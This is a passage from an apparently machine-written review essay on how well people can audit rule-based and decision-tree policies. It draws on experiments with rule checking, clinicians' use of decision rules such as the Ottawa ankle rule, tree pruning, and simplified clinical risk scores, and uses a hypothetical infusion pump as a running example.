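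In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules for a robot that plays capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always, or at some point, during a given period. For example, a rule might require the robot to reach the flag within 20 steps. Such rules don't fix every move, so many routes can satisfy them. Participants had to decide whether every permitted route would win, some would lose, or no route could satisfy the rules.

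Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets did guarantee a win, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants also approved rule sets more often than they rejected them, both when the rules guaranteed a win and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

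People familiar with this kind of logic scored only somewhat higher, and they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants preferred rules written in English to formulas and trees, but did not score significantly higher with the English rules.

An overall accuracy score can hide a bias toward approval. If one rule in 20 is faulty, an auditor who approves every rule is right 95% of the time but finds no faults. A test of auditors should therefore include planted faults and report separately how many the auditors catch.

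In a follow-up with the same short title, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgment by making them work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten sets of rules as sound or faulty. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling the rules sound, or one losing route before calling them faulty. One of these groups also got feedback from the software on whether its routes obeyed the rules.

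| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing routes took almost twice as long. All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but an overall accuracy of 65% means that people worked out the answer only about 30% of the time. These figures exclude eight people who gave up.

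The drawings show that people can follow rules correctly and still miss a fault. When the rules were faulty, participants drew correct routes more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. In the wrong answers, they had found a route that obeyed the rules and won, and concluded from it that the rules were sound. An auditor who traces 20 ordinary patients through the pump's policy and agrees with every action could make the same mistake.

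Psychologists have known about this habit since the 1960s. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes a task in which people see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and try to work out the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule is that the numbers increase. Many people fail to find it, apparently because they propose only sequences that fit their first guess, such as 3, 5 and 7, and never one that could prove it wrong.

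One of Hurley and colleagues' participants instead imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. An auditor of the pump could likewise start with the most dangerous action, raising the dose, and look for a patient it would harm. Only rule 3 raises the dose, and it doesn't mention oxygen. Neither experiment tested whether teaching people to search this way helps.

The size of the rules had no significant effect in either experiment. They ranged from 17 to 49 symbols in the first and from 43 to 97 in the second. If a condition such as "oxygen < 90" counts as three symbols, the longest had no more than about 32 conditions. So people missed faults even in rules much smaller than many trained policies. The pump would be easier to check in one respect, because its rules fix a single action for each situation, while the robot's rules left many routes open. Professional auditors would also have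 more than a few minutes per question.

### Visible models and missed mistakes

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices, most with help from a model. The model was linear, not rule-based. Its New York version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first three experiments, some people had a model with only these two inputs and others had one with eight. Within each group, only some could see the weights. The rounded predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behavior came from how the model was presented.

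People who could see the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best. In the first two experiments, those who saw all eight weights did worse than even the people who saw no weights.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The smaller model was easier to predict, but the number of inputs had no strong effect on how much people corrected the price.

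This harm from visible weights appeared in the first, second and fourth experiments but not in the third, where people had estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth experiment, it disappeared for people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. An auditor can guard against this by writing down what the pump should do for a patient before looking at what it does.

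The researchers had easily seen from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the apartment to exploit this. They understood linear models and were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were members of the public trying to estimate a price. An auditor is more like the researchers than the participants, whose position was closer to that of a nurse using the pump on a busy ward. Letting users see the rules is therefore a poor substitute for having someone search them for faults.

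### The asthma rule

Caruana (2017) describes a case in which a readable rule exposed a fault. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another program learned rules from the data, including one with a single condition: if the patient has asthma, the risk is lower.

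The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. They died less often because of the care they received, and a hospital that acted on the rule would have sent them home without that care. The network had probably learned the same pattern, so the researchers judged it unsafe and used logistic regression instead.

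Readers needed knowledge that the rule didn't contain. They had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous to find the rule suspicious, and how hospitals treated these patients to understand why it was still accurate. They also had to know what the hospital would do with the prediction to see the harm. A reader without medical knowledge could have traced every patient through the rule perfectly, and a test on more records from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed its accuracy.

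*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that such a pattern is not necessarily right or wrong. How the model is used matters, because the same pattern could be useful for estimating how many patients will die under the usual care but dangerous for deciding who receives that care.

The rules also missed some faults. The data contained similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and the network had probably learned them too, but the rule learner had produced no rules about them. The researchers noticed these patterns only much later, in a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Anyone who uses a short set of rules as a guide to a larger model has this problem, because the rules can leave out the part that contains a fault.

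### Whether longer rules are clearer

Some evidence suggests that people sometimes find larger models clearer. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* describes a 2011 experiment in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of different sizes. The students rated the larger models as more comprehensible for data about labor, a subject they were expected to know, but preferred the smaller ones for data about contact lenses, which they knew less about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps can help people who already know the subject but make a model harder to follow for those who don't.

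*On Cognitive Preferences* also reports new experiments on single rules. In the first, 258 people compared a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases, and chose the one they found more plausible. For example, one rule might identify edible mushrooms by smell alone, and the other by gills, stalk, ring and spores together. People tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities. Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

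Part of this preference came from misreading the word "and". In a second experiment, the entry quiz required people to recognize that a rule is worse if its conditions cannot all be true at once. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared. The correlation between length and plausibility fell from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, so the misreading does not fully explain the preference there.

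The quiz was also a small test of fault detection. With the new questions, its failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. An auditor who can't see that two conditions contradict each other will not notice that a rule that requires both never applies.

Extra detail can make a claim seem more likely, even though it can't raise the claim's probability. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a woman with a history of political activism. Most judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable.

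People can also overrate a rule whose success rate is based on few cases. In a third experiment, participants saw how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. They favored rules with higher success rates, but the number of films had no measurable effect on their preferences, even though a rate based on 55 films is much less reliable than one based on 995. Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts, such as "80 out of 100", because people make fewer errors with them than with percentages.

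None of this shows that longer rules make faults easier to find. *On Cognitive Preferences* told participants they did not need to check whether the rules were correct. Kliegr and colleagues, two of whom also worked on those experiments, acknowledge that someone who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it.

The pump's rule 3 shows that a rule can look plausible and still be unsafe. In the rule list it reads "if the pain score is above 6, raise", which may look reckless on its own. In the rule set it also requires normal breathing and no recent rise in the dose, so it looks much more careful. Both versions have the same fault, and a reader might catch it sooner in the shorter one because that version looks less safe.

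Longer rules could still help readers who know the subject, because they can compare each extra condition with their experience. Testing this would require planting the same fault in a short and a long version of one policy and counting how many experts find it in each, which none of these experiments did.

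## Whether clinicians remember and follow the rules they are given

Researchers have also studied how clinicians use decision rules at work by surveying them, testing them on written cases and searching their records, but these methods measure different things. Awareness means knowing that a rule exists, recall means being able to state its conditions, application means working out its result for a particular patient, and adherence means following the rule.

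A nurse could know that the pump follows written rules but be unable to list them, or could apply the rules perfectly and then override the pump. A nurse who has never read the rules may still follow one by stopping the pump when a patient's breathing slows.

### Who has heard of the rules

*Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* combines 39 studies from 15 countries, with 12,048 clinicians and 7,157 patients. The table gives its medians. The last column comes from patients' notes, and the other two come from surveys of clinicians.

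| Rule | Clinicians aware of it | Clinicians who say they usually use it | Patients whose notes suggest its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian C-Spine | 84% | 56% | 71% |
| Ottawa ankle | 71% | 57% | 59% |
| Canadian CT Head | 42% | 28% | 53% |
| Ottawa knee | 18% | 18% | 58% |
| NEXUS | Not reported | 7% | 77% |

A rule's length doesn't explain how well known it is. Of the four rules, the C-Spine rule was the best known, with nine conditions, and the knee rule was the least known, with five. Country and profession seem to matter more. The ankle rule was known to 99% of clinicians in Canada, where it comes from, but to only 10% of a group of clinical educators in Australia. The CT Head rule was familiar to 60% of emergency physicians but only 7% of radiologists.

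Only 18% of clinicians knew the knee rule, but the notes of 58% of patients suggested its use. These figures come from studies of different people, and the 58% may include patients whose doctors did not use the rule. Researchers looked for notes that mentioned the findings in the rule, and a doctor who has never heard of it may still write down whether a patient can walk. The 7% for NEXUS is also doubtful, because it comes from a single survey that was mainly about two other rules.

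### Recalling a handful of conditions

Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues (2004), in *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules*, set out to test whether Canadian emergency physicians could remember the ankle rule, which more than 90% of them reportedly used. *Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians' Radiography Decisions* (Syrowatka, 2012) gives the results that Brehaut's group published in 2005. About 90% of the physicians said they used the rule always or most of the time when it applied, but only 33% could pick out all of its conditions, and nothing else, from a list of findings. So at most about 37% of the regular users passed this test (33% out of 90%). Even fewer could probably have written out the rule without a list.

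The scoring was strict, because one wrong choice meant failing. If the list had ten findings and a physician judged each correctly 90% of the time, they would get the whole list right only 35% of the time. Many physicians who failed may therefore have known most of the rule. In an audit, though, one forgotten condition can cause a mistake. A nurse who remembers everything about the pump except the 15-minute wait would expect it to raise the dose when it actually holds.

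Physicians also used facts that are not in the rule. When deciding whether to order an X-ray, 55% considered the patient's age and 41% considered whether the patient had broken a bone in the past year. Age was a condition in the first version of the ankle rule and is still one in the knee rule, so some physicians may have mixed up two versions or two rules.

The survey is good evidence that experts forget parts of even very short rules. Fear of lawsuits, lack of time or disagreement with a rule might stop a physician from following it, but they don't explain why the physician can't recognize its conditions in a questionnaire. According to Syrowatka, mistakes were more common among physicians who used the rule inconsistently, worked in emergency medicine part-time or had more experience, so the number of conditions isn't the only factor.

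A test on the knee rule had an even lower pass rate. The review of five imaging rules reports that only 2% of physicians answered all five questions correctly, but 79% missed only one. If the questions had been equally hard and the answers independent, at most 41% would be expected to miss exactly one. One question was therefore probably much harder than the rest, and the 2% reflects its difficulty more than physicians' knowledge of the rule.

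In separate surveys, 89% of physicians said the ankle rule was easy to remember, and 60% said the same of the longer C-Spine rule. Length may explain some of the difference, but the C-Spine rule was also new at the time, while the ankle rule had been in use for about a decade.

According to the review, 63% of respondents to the C-Spine survey called the rule too complicated, although 76% found it easy to use. If both figures describe the same people, at least 39% gave both answers. The 63% may describe a smaller group, such as physicians who did not use the rule, but the review does not state who was in it. In another survey, 15% of emergency physicians complained that decision rules were too simple, and 6% complained that they were difficult to use.

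Some physicians don't expect to memorize longer guidance. *Barriers and facilitators affecting implementation of the Canadian clinical practice guidelines* reports interviews about a decision aid for dangerous conditions of the aorta, the body's main artery. Some emergency physicians found the aid straightforward, but others said it was too long to memorize, and several wanted it as a mobile app. In *The development of a guideline implementability tool (GUIDE-IT)*, a family physician described guidelines with 30 recommendations as overwhelming and asked for the five most important ones.

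### Applying the ankle rule to written cases

Syrowatka also analyzed 113 Canadian emergency physicians' answers on whether they would order an X-ray in 20 written cases of ankle injury. Each case gave eight facts about the patient: the two findings in the ankle rule (bone tenderness and inability to bear weight) and six others, such as swelling, age and sex.

| Findings in the case | Cases | What the rule says | Decisions that matched the rule |
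|---|---|---|---|
| Bone tenderness and inability to bear weight | 5 | X-ray | 98.2% |
| Bone tenderness only | 5 | X-ray | 92.0% |
| Inability to bear weight only | 5 | X-ray | 90.1% |
| Neither | 5 | No X-ray | 74.7% |
| All cases | 20 | | 88.8% |

The overall score of 88.8% is less impressive given that a physician who ordered an X-ray for everyone would have scored 75%. The physicians were also more likely to order an X-ray when both findings were present than when only one was, although the rule joins the findings with "or" and so treats these cases alike. Syrowatka suggests that they saw the two findings as cumulative evidence.

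In a quarter of the decisions on patients with neither finding, the physician ordered an X-ray anyway. Some physicians may have misremembered the rule, while others may have known it and preferred to be safe. Their answers can't distinguish these explanations because the question was what they would do. Forgetting the text may not have been the main problem, since the decisions of physicians who had read the rule in the past few days or weeks agreed with it 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for those who had not read it for years.

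One physician matched the rule in all 20 cases while giving considerable weight to the patient's age. Eight yes-or-no facts can combine in 256 ways, so the 20 cases covered less than 8% of the combinations, and two different policies could agree on all 20 cases.

Physicians did better in a validation study in Adelaide, where the purpose was to test the rule. They interpreted it correctly for 97.3% of patients, according to *Adequacy of clinical information in X-ray referrals for traumatic ankle injury* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2020). People who traced cases through small trees in the animal survey were almost equally accurate, at 97.6%.

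A test on the CT Head rule gave much lower scores. The review of imaging rules reports that senior physicians correctly answered 59% of questions on four written cases, and nurse practitioners 51%. Doctors in their first, second and third years of training scored 75%, 50% and 25%. Each of these three scores could come from one person, since there were only four cases, so they don't show that doctors get worse with training.

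### Two audits of X-ray requests

Gomes and colleagues checked 262 requests for ankle X-rays at a hospital in South Australia. A request met the rule if its text described ankle pain and at least one of the findings that call for an X-ray.

| Who requested the X-ray | Requests | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapists | 44 | 77.3% |
| Nurses | 81 | 65.4% |
| Consultants | 13 | 61.5% |
| Junior doctors | 124 | 54.8% |

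Only the difference between junior doctors and physiotherapists was statistically significant, and even that may partly reflect how fully each profession fills in the form. Radiologists reported a fracture or possible fracture in 30% of patients whose requests did not meet the rule and 27% of those whose requests did. If the requests described the ankles fully, the rule missed 30 of the 74 fractures, whereas in the pooled studies it misses fewer than one in a hundred. Clinicians had probably found tenderness in many of the patients with missed fractures and not written it down.

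*Evaluating Compliance With the Ottawa Rules* (Dalla Ali, Alhiraki and Naeem, 2024) reports two audits of ankle and knee X-rays at an English hospital, one before and one after the hospital held a training session, put up posters, and sent out leaflets and emails.

| | First audit (388 X-rays) | Second audit (260 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle requests that met the rule | 33.1% | 75.8% |
| Knee requests that met the rule | 74.6% | 89.9% |
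| Ankle X-rays with a significant finding | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Knee X-rays with a significant finding | 18.0% | 18.9% |

Adherence to the ankle rule more than doubled between the two audits although its conditions stayed the same, so the rule's length can't explain why adherence was so low at first. Some clinicians may only have learned what to write on the form, but this would not by itself explain why more of the ankle X-rays showed a significant finding. Without a comparison hospital, it's hard to say how much of the change came from the training and reminders.

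Adherence was higher for the knee rule in both audits, even though it has one more condition than the ankle rule. Dalla Ali and colleagues attribute this to its age condition. The rule justifies a knee X-ray for anyone 55 or over, and nearly two-thirds of the patients were that old. A clinician who X-rayed every injured knee would therefore have met the rule most of the time, even without knowing the rule.

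Both audits included only patients who had an X-ray, so they excluded patients whom clinicians correctly decided not to X-ray and patients who needed an X-ray but were sent home without one.

### The ankle rule in ordering software

If clinicians forget a rule, a hospital can give them a copy to consult. In one survey about the C-Spine rule, 89% of clinicians said a laminated flowchart in the office would help them use it, and 56% said online access would.

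Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, built the ankle and foot rules into the software that clinicians at an American urgent care center used to order X-rays. To order one, a clinician had to go through four screens of questions about the patient. If the rules did not call for the X-ray, another screen showed this, and the clinician could cancel the order or proceed anyway. The researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to work with or without these screens, but only 26 of them saw eligible patients.

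| | With the screens | Without the screens |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who saw eligible patients | 10 | 16 |
| Patient visits | 258 | 374 |
| Decisions that matched the ankle rule | 92.6% | 61.8% |
| Decisions that matched the foot rule | 81.0% | 63.6% |
| Visits with an ankle X-ray | 64.3% | 48.9% |
| Visits with a foot X-ray | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Visits with a significant fracture | 10.1% | 4.8% |

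Documented adherence was much higher with the screens, but so was the use of ankle X-rays, which the rule is meant to reduce. Tajmir and colleagues think the additional X-rays may reflect the higher fracture rate in that group. The difference in fracture rates also suggests that randomization did not produce comparable groups. The mix of staff differed too, with physician assistants making up six of the 10 clinicians with the screens and four of the 16 without them.

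Better records may explain part of the rise in adherence. The screens required clinicians to enter every finding, whereas the other group wrote ordinary notes, which often left findings out. Clinicians could also have entered false findings to avoid the warning. To check for this, the researchers compared the entries with the notes for 158 visits. The two contradicted each other in 1.3% of these visits and clearly agreed in 10.7%. In the remaining 88%, the notes had too little detail to tell.

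Even a real rise to 92.6% wouldn't mean that the clinicians understood the rule better. They entered each finding and the software calculated the answer, so a clinician who had forgotten the rule, or never learned it, could still follow it.

### Whether clinicians follow complex guidelines less

Clinical guidelines vary much more in complexity than the ankle rule, which can't show what happens as rules get longer. In *Evaluating the Message*, Grilli and Lomas (1994) collected studies of how often clinicians follow official guidelines. A 1992 working paper with the results reports average adherence of 54.5% across 143 recommendations. Adherence was 41.9% for complex procedures and 55.9% for simpler ones.

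This difference is weak evidence about the size of rules. Judging by the averages, only about 14 of the 143 recommendations were in the complex group, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.05). Grilli and Lomas also rated the complexity of the medical procedure, not the length of the recommendation, and a one-sentence recommendation can call for a difficult operation.

Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998), in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, defined complexity in a way that is closer to policy size. They called a recommendation complex if it had many elements and contained a complex decision tree or many conditions. They compared 47 recommendations with 12,880 decisions by 61 Dutch general practitioners, who followed the recommendations 61% of the time.

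| Attribute of the recommendation | Followed when present | Followed when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Vague | 36% | 67% |
| Requires a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

Complexity also had some influence, but controversy, vagueness and a change of routine predicted adherence best. Together, these three attributes explained only 17% of the variation in adherence. The ratings were uncertain, since the four raters agreed only moderately about which recommendations had which attributes (average kappa 0.46).

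The result for vague recommendations is a reason not to shorten rules too much. A precise recommendation has to specify which patients it covers and what to do in each situation, which may take more conditions. "Be careful with patients who have low oxygen" is shorter than a rule with a threshold and an action, but two nurses could follow it in opposite ways.

Other research also gives complexity a smaller or less certain role. *Attributes of clinical recommendations that influence change in practice* (2002) examined 42 recommendations in 16 Scottish gynecology units. Of 13 attributes, only fitting clinicians' values and not requiring a change in fixed routines were independently linked to higher adherence. *Factors influencing the implementation of clinical guidelines for health care professionals* reports that complexity was the guideline characteristic earlier reviews mentioned most often.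 But its definition of a simple guideline includes being easy to try out and needing no special resources, and the reviews behind this finding scored low on quality.

Complex guidelines may also take more time. *Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence* assumes that they create more work, which makes busy general practitioners less likely to adopt them. A doctor might fully understand a long guideline and still not have time to follow it. None of these studies measured how well clinicians understood the recommendations, so the lower adherence rates can't show how large a guideline can get before clinicians stop understanding it.

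### Reasons for departing from a rule

Many clinicians know what a rule says and choose not to follow it. In one survey covered by the review of imaging rules, 17% of emergency physicians thought using decision rules made a lawsuit more likely. In another, only 43% of physicians thought such rules protected them against complaints. Some clinicians set a standard that almost no rule can meet. In one survey, 52% of emergency physicians would use a rule only if it caught every case, which even the ankle rule does not do.

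A physician who departs from a rule may also have evidence for doing so. Morgenstern describes a study of doctors in training in which the ankle rule caught 89% of fractures and the doctors' own judgment caught 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the rule correctly cleared only 26% of patients without a fracture, while the doctors cleared 68%. At these rates, if 15 of 100 patients had fractures, the rule would find about 13 of them with 76 X-rays, and judgment would find about 12 with 40. A doctor who understands this trade-off might reasonably choose either.

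The Dutch College of General Practitioners emphasizes in each of its guidelines that factors in the individual patient may justify a reasonable departure from it (Grol and colleagues, 1995). Some of the decisions that did not match the recommendations may therefore have been consistent with the guidelines as a whole.

In the first English audit, Dalla Ali and colleagues separately analysed X-ray requests that did not meet the rules but had a valid clinical reason. Of the 25 X-rays in this group with a recorded result, 12 (48%) showed a significant finding, compared with 22.6% of those that met the rules and 18.9% of those with neither justification. The group is small, but the clinicians seem to have had good reasons for departing from the rules in these cases.

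The same can happen with the pump. Suppose a nurse stops it from raising the dose for a patient with severe pain and an oxygen level of 86%. A hospital that measured only adherence would count this as a failure, although the nurse has found the fault in rule 3. Another nurse might do the same because they forgot that the pump raises the dose for severe pain. The hospital could distinguish the two only by asking each nurse why they did it.

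## Cutting a policy down and what it costs

An auditor who can't understand a whole policy may be able to understand a shorter version. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) describes an early chess program that was fully explained by a decision tree, but the tree was so complex that chess experts had trouble understanding it. Most ways of shortening a tree change some of its actions, so the auditor needs to know which actions change and how much harm that could do.

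### Merging, capping and pruning

The mildest cut merges neighboring leaves that give the same action, which changes no decision. Ringer and Tokic merge such leaves after every other kind of cut, because removing a branch often puts two identical leaves side by side. They suggest that distillation also produces duplicates, since the program that grows the tree has no penalty for unnecessary tests.

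Capping the depth is more severe. It replaces every test below a chosen level with a leaf that gives the most common action among the recorded cases that reach it. Suppose most of the pump's patients have normal breathing, no recent rise, mild pain and good oxygen, so "hold" is the most common action at the lower levels.

| Pump's tree | Leaves | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 4 | 5 | None |
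| Capped at depth 3 | 4 | Low oxygen alone no longer stops the pump |
| Capped at depth 2, then merged | 2 | The pump never raises the dose |

With the cap at depth 2, both answers to "did the dose rise in the last 15 minutes?" lead to "hold", so that test disappears too. The policy now has two leaves and is very easy to understand, but it no longer treats pain, because it only stops the pump when breathing is slow and holds the dose otherwise.

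Another method cuts wherever the recorded cases almost all get the same action. Ringer and Tokic measure how mixed the actions are with

impurity = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of cases at that point that get action k. If the pump holds in 999 of 1,000 cases and stops in one, the impurity is only about 0.002. The method would probably turn that branch into a "hold" leaf, even if the one stop saved a patient's life.

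### Removing the branches a policy seldom uses

Ringer and Tokic's most elaborate method removes branches according to how often the policy uses them, and checks the return after each cut:

1. Run the policy in a simulator and count the visits to each node, meaning each test or leaf.
2. Choose a batch of the least visited nodes. The batch size is the square root of the policy's size, rounded down to a power of two, or 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
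3. Remove the batch and measure the return of the shorter tree.
4. If the return is high enough, keep the cut, merge identical leaves and count the visits again.
5. If it is too low, split the batch in half and try each half separately, if necessary down to single nodes. Set aside any node that fails on its own.
6. When only failed nodes remain, try them again, and stop when the tree can't lose any of them.

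Halving the batch saves a lot of simulation. If only one of 32 nodes is essential, the program can find it and remove the other 31 after 11 measurements.

The rule for accepting a cut sets a minimum return for the next tree:

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Here R_prev is the return of the previous tree, and Δ is the largest drop allowed in one cut, a fixed share δ of the original return. Φ is a floor for the whole process. When the original return is positive, Φ equals that return times a second parameter, φ. Γ is a ceiling equal to the original return minus Δ.

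Suppose the original tree earns 236.5, δ is 5% and φ is 60%. Then Δ is 11.8, the floor is 141.9 and the ceiling is 224.7.

| Return of the previous tree | Minus Δ | Minimum for the next tree |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 238.2 | 224.7 (ceiling) |
| 230 | 218.2 | 218.2 |
| 150 | 138.2 | 141.9 (floor) |

The ceiling keeps one lucky score from blocking all later cuts. The floor limits the total loss, since the rule compares each tree only with the one just before it and small losses can add up. Eight cuts that each lose the full 11.8 points would lower the score from 236.5 to the floor.

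The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives a different rule, which takes the lower of the floor and R_prev − Δ. With the same numbers, if the previous tree scored 230, the next would need only 141.9, so a single cut could lower the score by 88 points. If the previous tree scored 150, the next would need only 138.2, which is below the floor. Anyone who reuses the method should check which rule their program uses.

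### From 1,024 leaves to 32

Ringer and Tokic report the returns of selected trees on a task where the policy lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon. The spread is the reported variation around each average return.

| Leaves | Trees listed | Return | Mean of the returns | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 236.5 | 236.5 | 96 |
| 654 to 887 | 4 | 218.1 to 230.6 | 223.7 | 96 to 126 |
| 116 to 126 | 5 | 136.8 to 163.5 | 148.4 | 146 to 164 |
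| 29 to 33 | 5 | 168.2 to 206.4 | 187.2 | 91 to 157 |

The tree with 32 leaves scored 206.4, or 87% of the original return with 3% of the leaves. That score is probably a little high, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The tree with 33 leaves scored 194.1, and the one with 31 scored 168.2. The mean of the five smallest trees, 187.2, or 79% of the original return, is a more cautious estimate of the return from about 30 leaves on this task.

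All five trees with about 120 leaves scored below all five of the smallest trees, which noise is less likely to explain than a single low score. The larger trees' returns also varied more, as they would if the spacecraft still landed well in most runs but crashed more often. An auditor who stopped cutting at the first serious drop in return would have missed the better tree with 32 leaves.

The drop from 32 leaves to 31 also suggests how large the tolerance was. If the program used the listed returns to decide which cuts to accept, and followed the rule in the main text, then it allowed a loss of 38 points, or at least 16% of the original return, in one step that removed a single leaf.

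On other tasks, pruning reduced performance less. A policy for balancing a pole on a cart performed as well after it was pruned from eight leaves to six. On Acrobot, in which the policy swings up a two-part arm, the return sometimes rose during pruning, perhaps because the removed branches were overfitted. On most tasks, though, the return fell sharply once the policy shrank below some size. Pruning by use with a check on the return did better on most tasks than capping the depth or pruning by impurity.

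Ringer and Tokic did not test any people, but the experiments with readers suggest that cutting the policy from 1,024 leaves to 32 would help auditors much more with describing it or finding odd exceptions than with tracing one decision.

### What distillation loses before the first cut

A distilled tree may perform worse than the network it imitates even before any pruning. Ringer and Tokic compared the two at that stage, with each tree limited to 1,024 leaves.

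| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Tree as a share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Moon landing | 262 | 236 | 90% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

The walking tree was also much less consistent, with a spread of 1,061 against the network's 401. Ringer and Tokic think the trees for running and walking probably needed more leaves. If so, a tree that performs well on these tasks would have to be even longer than 1,024 leaves, which is already too long for an auditor to read comfortably. The walking tree still passed the return of 1,500 that Ringer and Tokic had set as the mark of steady forward movement, so half the network's return may be acceptable for some jobs.

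More leaves don't always help. The tree for driving a car out of a valley never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048, and got almost the same return as its network. On another version of the moon landing, the tree scored 233 and the network scored 149, possibly because the network had overfitted.

### Dropping inputs

Removing an input deletes every test that uses it. Without the check for a recent rise, the pump's policy covers eight possible situations instead of 16. The pump's action changes in only three of the original 16, but in two of those it now raises a dose that has just gone up. Because the drug takes time to work, the pump could raise the dose repeatedly while the patient is still in pain.

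Medical researchers have measured what is lost when a risk score uses fewer inputs. The Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index (PESI) estimates how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung is to die within 30 days, to help doctors identify those at low risk. It combines 11 items with different weights, which makes it hard to memorize and to calculate in a busy emergency department (Zhou, Ben and colleagues, 2012, *The prognostic value of pulmonary embolism severity index in acute pulmonary embolism*). *Simplification of the pulmonary embolism severity index for prognostication* (2010) introduced a version with six items worth one point each. It classes patients with no points as low risk and everyone else as high risk.

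Venetz, Jiménez and colleagues (2011), in *A comparison of the original and simplified Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index*, applied both versions to 15,531 patients. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than one who survived, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

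| | Original, 11 items | Simplified, 6 items |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Patients classed as low risk | 40.9% | 36.8% |
| Deaths among low-risk patients | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Share of deaths that the score had classed as high risk | 90% | 89% |

The simplified index was almost as good at identifying patients in danger, but it classed fewer of the safe patients as low risk. In *Risk stratifying emergency department patients with acute pulmonary embolism*, Vinson, Ballard and colleagues (2016) found a larger gap among 3,006 cases in American community hospitals. The original index classed 41.0% as low risk and the simplified one 27.5%. The simplified index moved 443 low-risk patients into the higher-risk group, although only 0.7% of them died, and Vinson and colleagues warn that this could lead to unnecessary hospital stays. *Comparative analysis of clinical decision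 tools for acute pulmonary embolism*, a more recent hospital study, reports a specificity of 32.8% for the simplified index and 42.4% for the original.

Zhou and colleagues pooled 21 studies and concluded that the two versions are about equally accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.79 for each. This conflicts with the result of Venetz and colleagues less than it seems to, because the pooled analysis used only the division into low and high risk, ignoring the original index's finer ranking, and mostly compared different groups of patients. In one of the pooled studies, which applied both versions to the same 1,206 patients, the simplified index was safer because it classed fewer patients as low risk. It put 369 in that group, of whom 6 died, while the original put 431 there, of whom 16 died.

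Doctors have also lengthened a score when it left out too much. CHADS2 estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to help decide who needs a blood thinner. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. Its successor, CHA2DS2-VASc, adds one point each for blood vessel disease, being 65 to 74 and being female, and raises the score for being 75 or older from one point to two.

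A 70-year-old woman who has had a heart attack but has none of the risk factors in CHADS2, the older score, gets 0 on it, the same as a healthy 40-year-old man. On CHA2DS2-VASc she gets 3 and he still gets 0. The added items therefore help most at the bottom of the scale, where doctors decide whether to treat a patient at all. They also raise the number of possible combinations of risk factors from 32 to 192, although a doctor who adds up points doesn't have to consider each combination separately.

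### Rounding the weights

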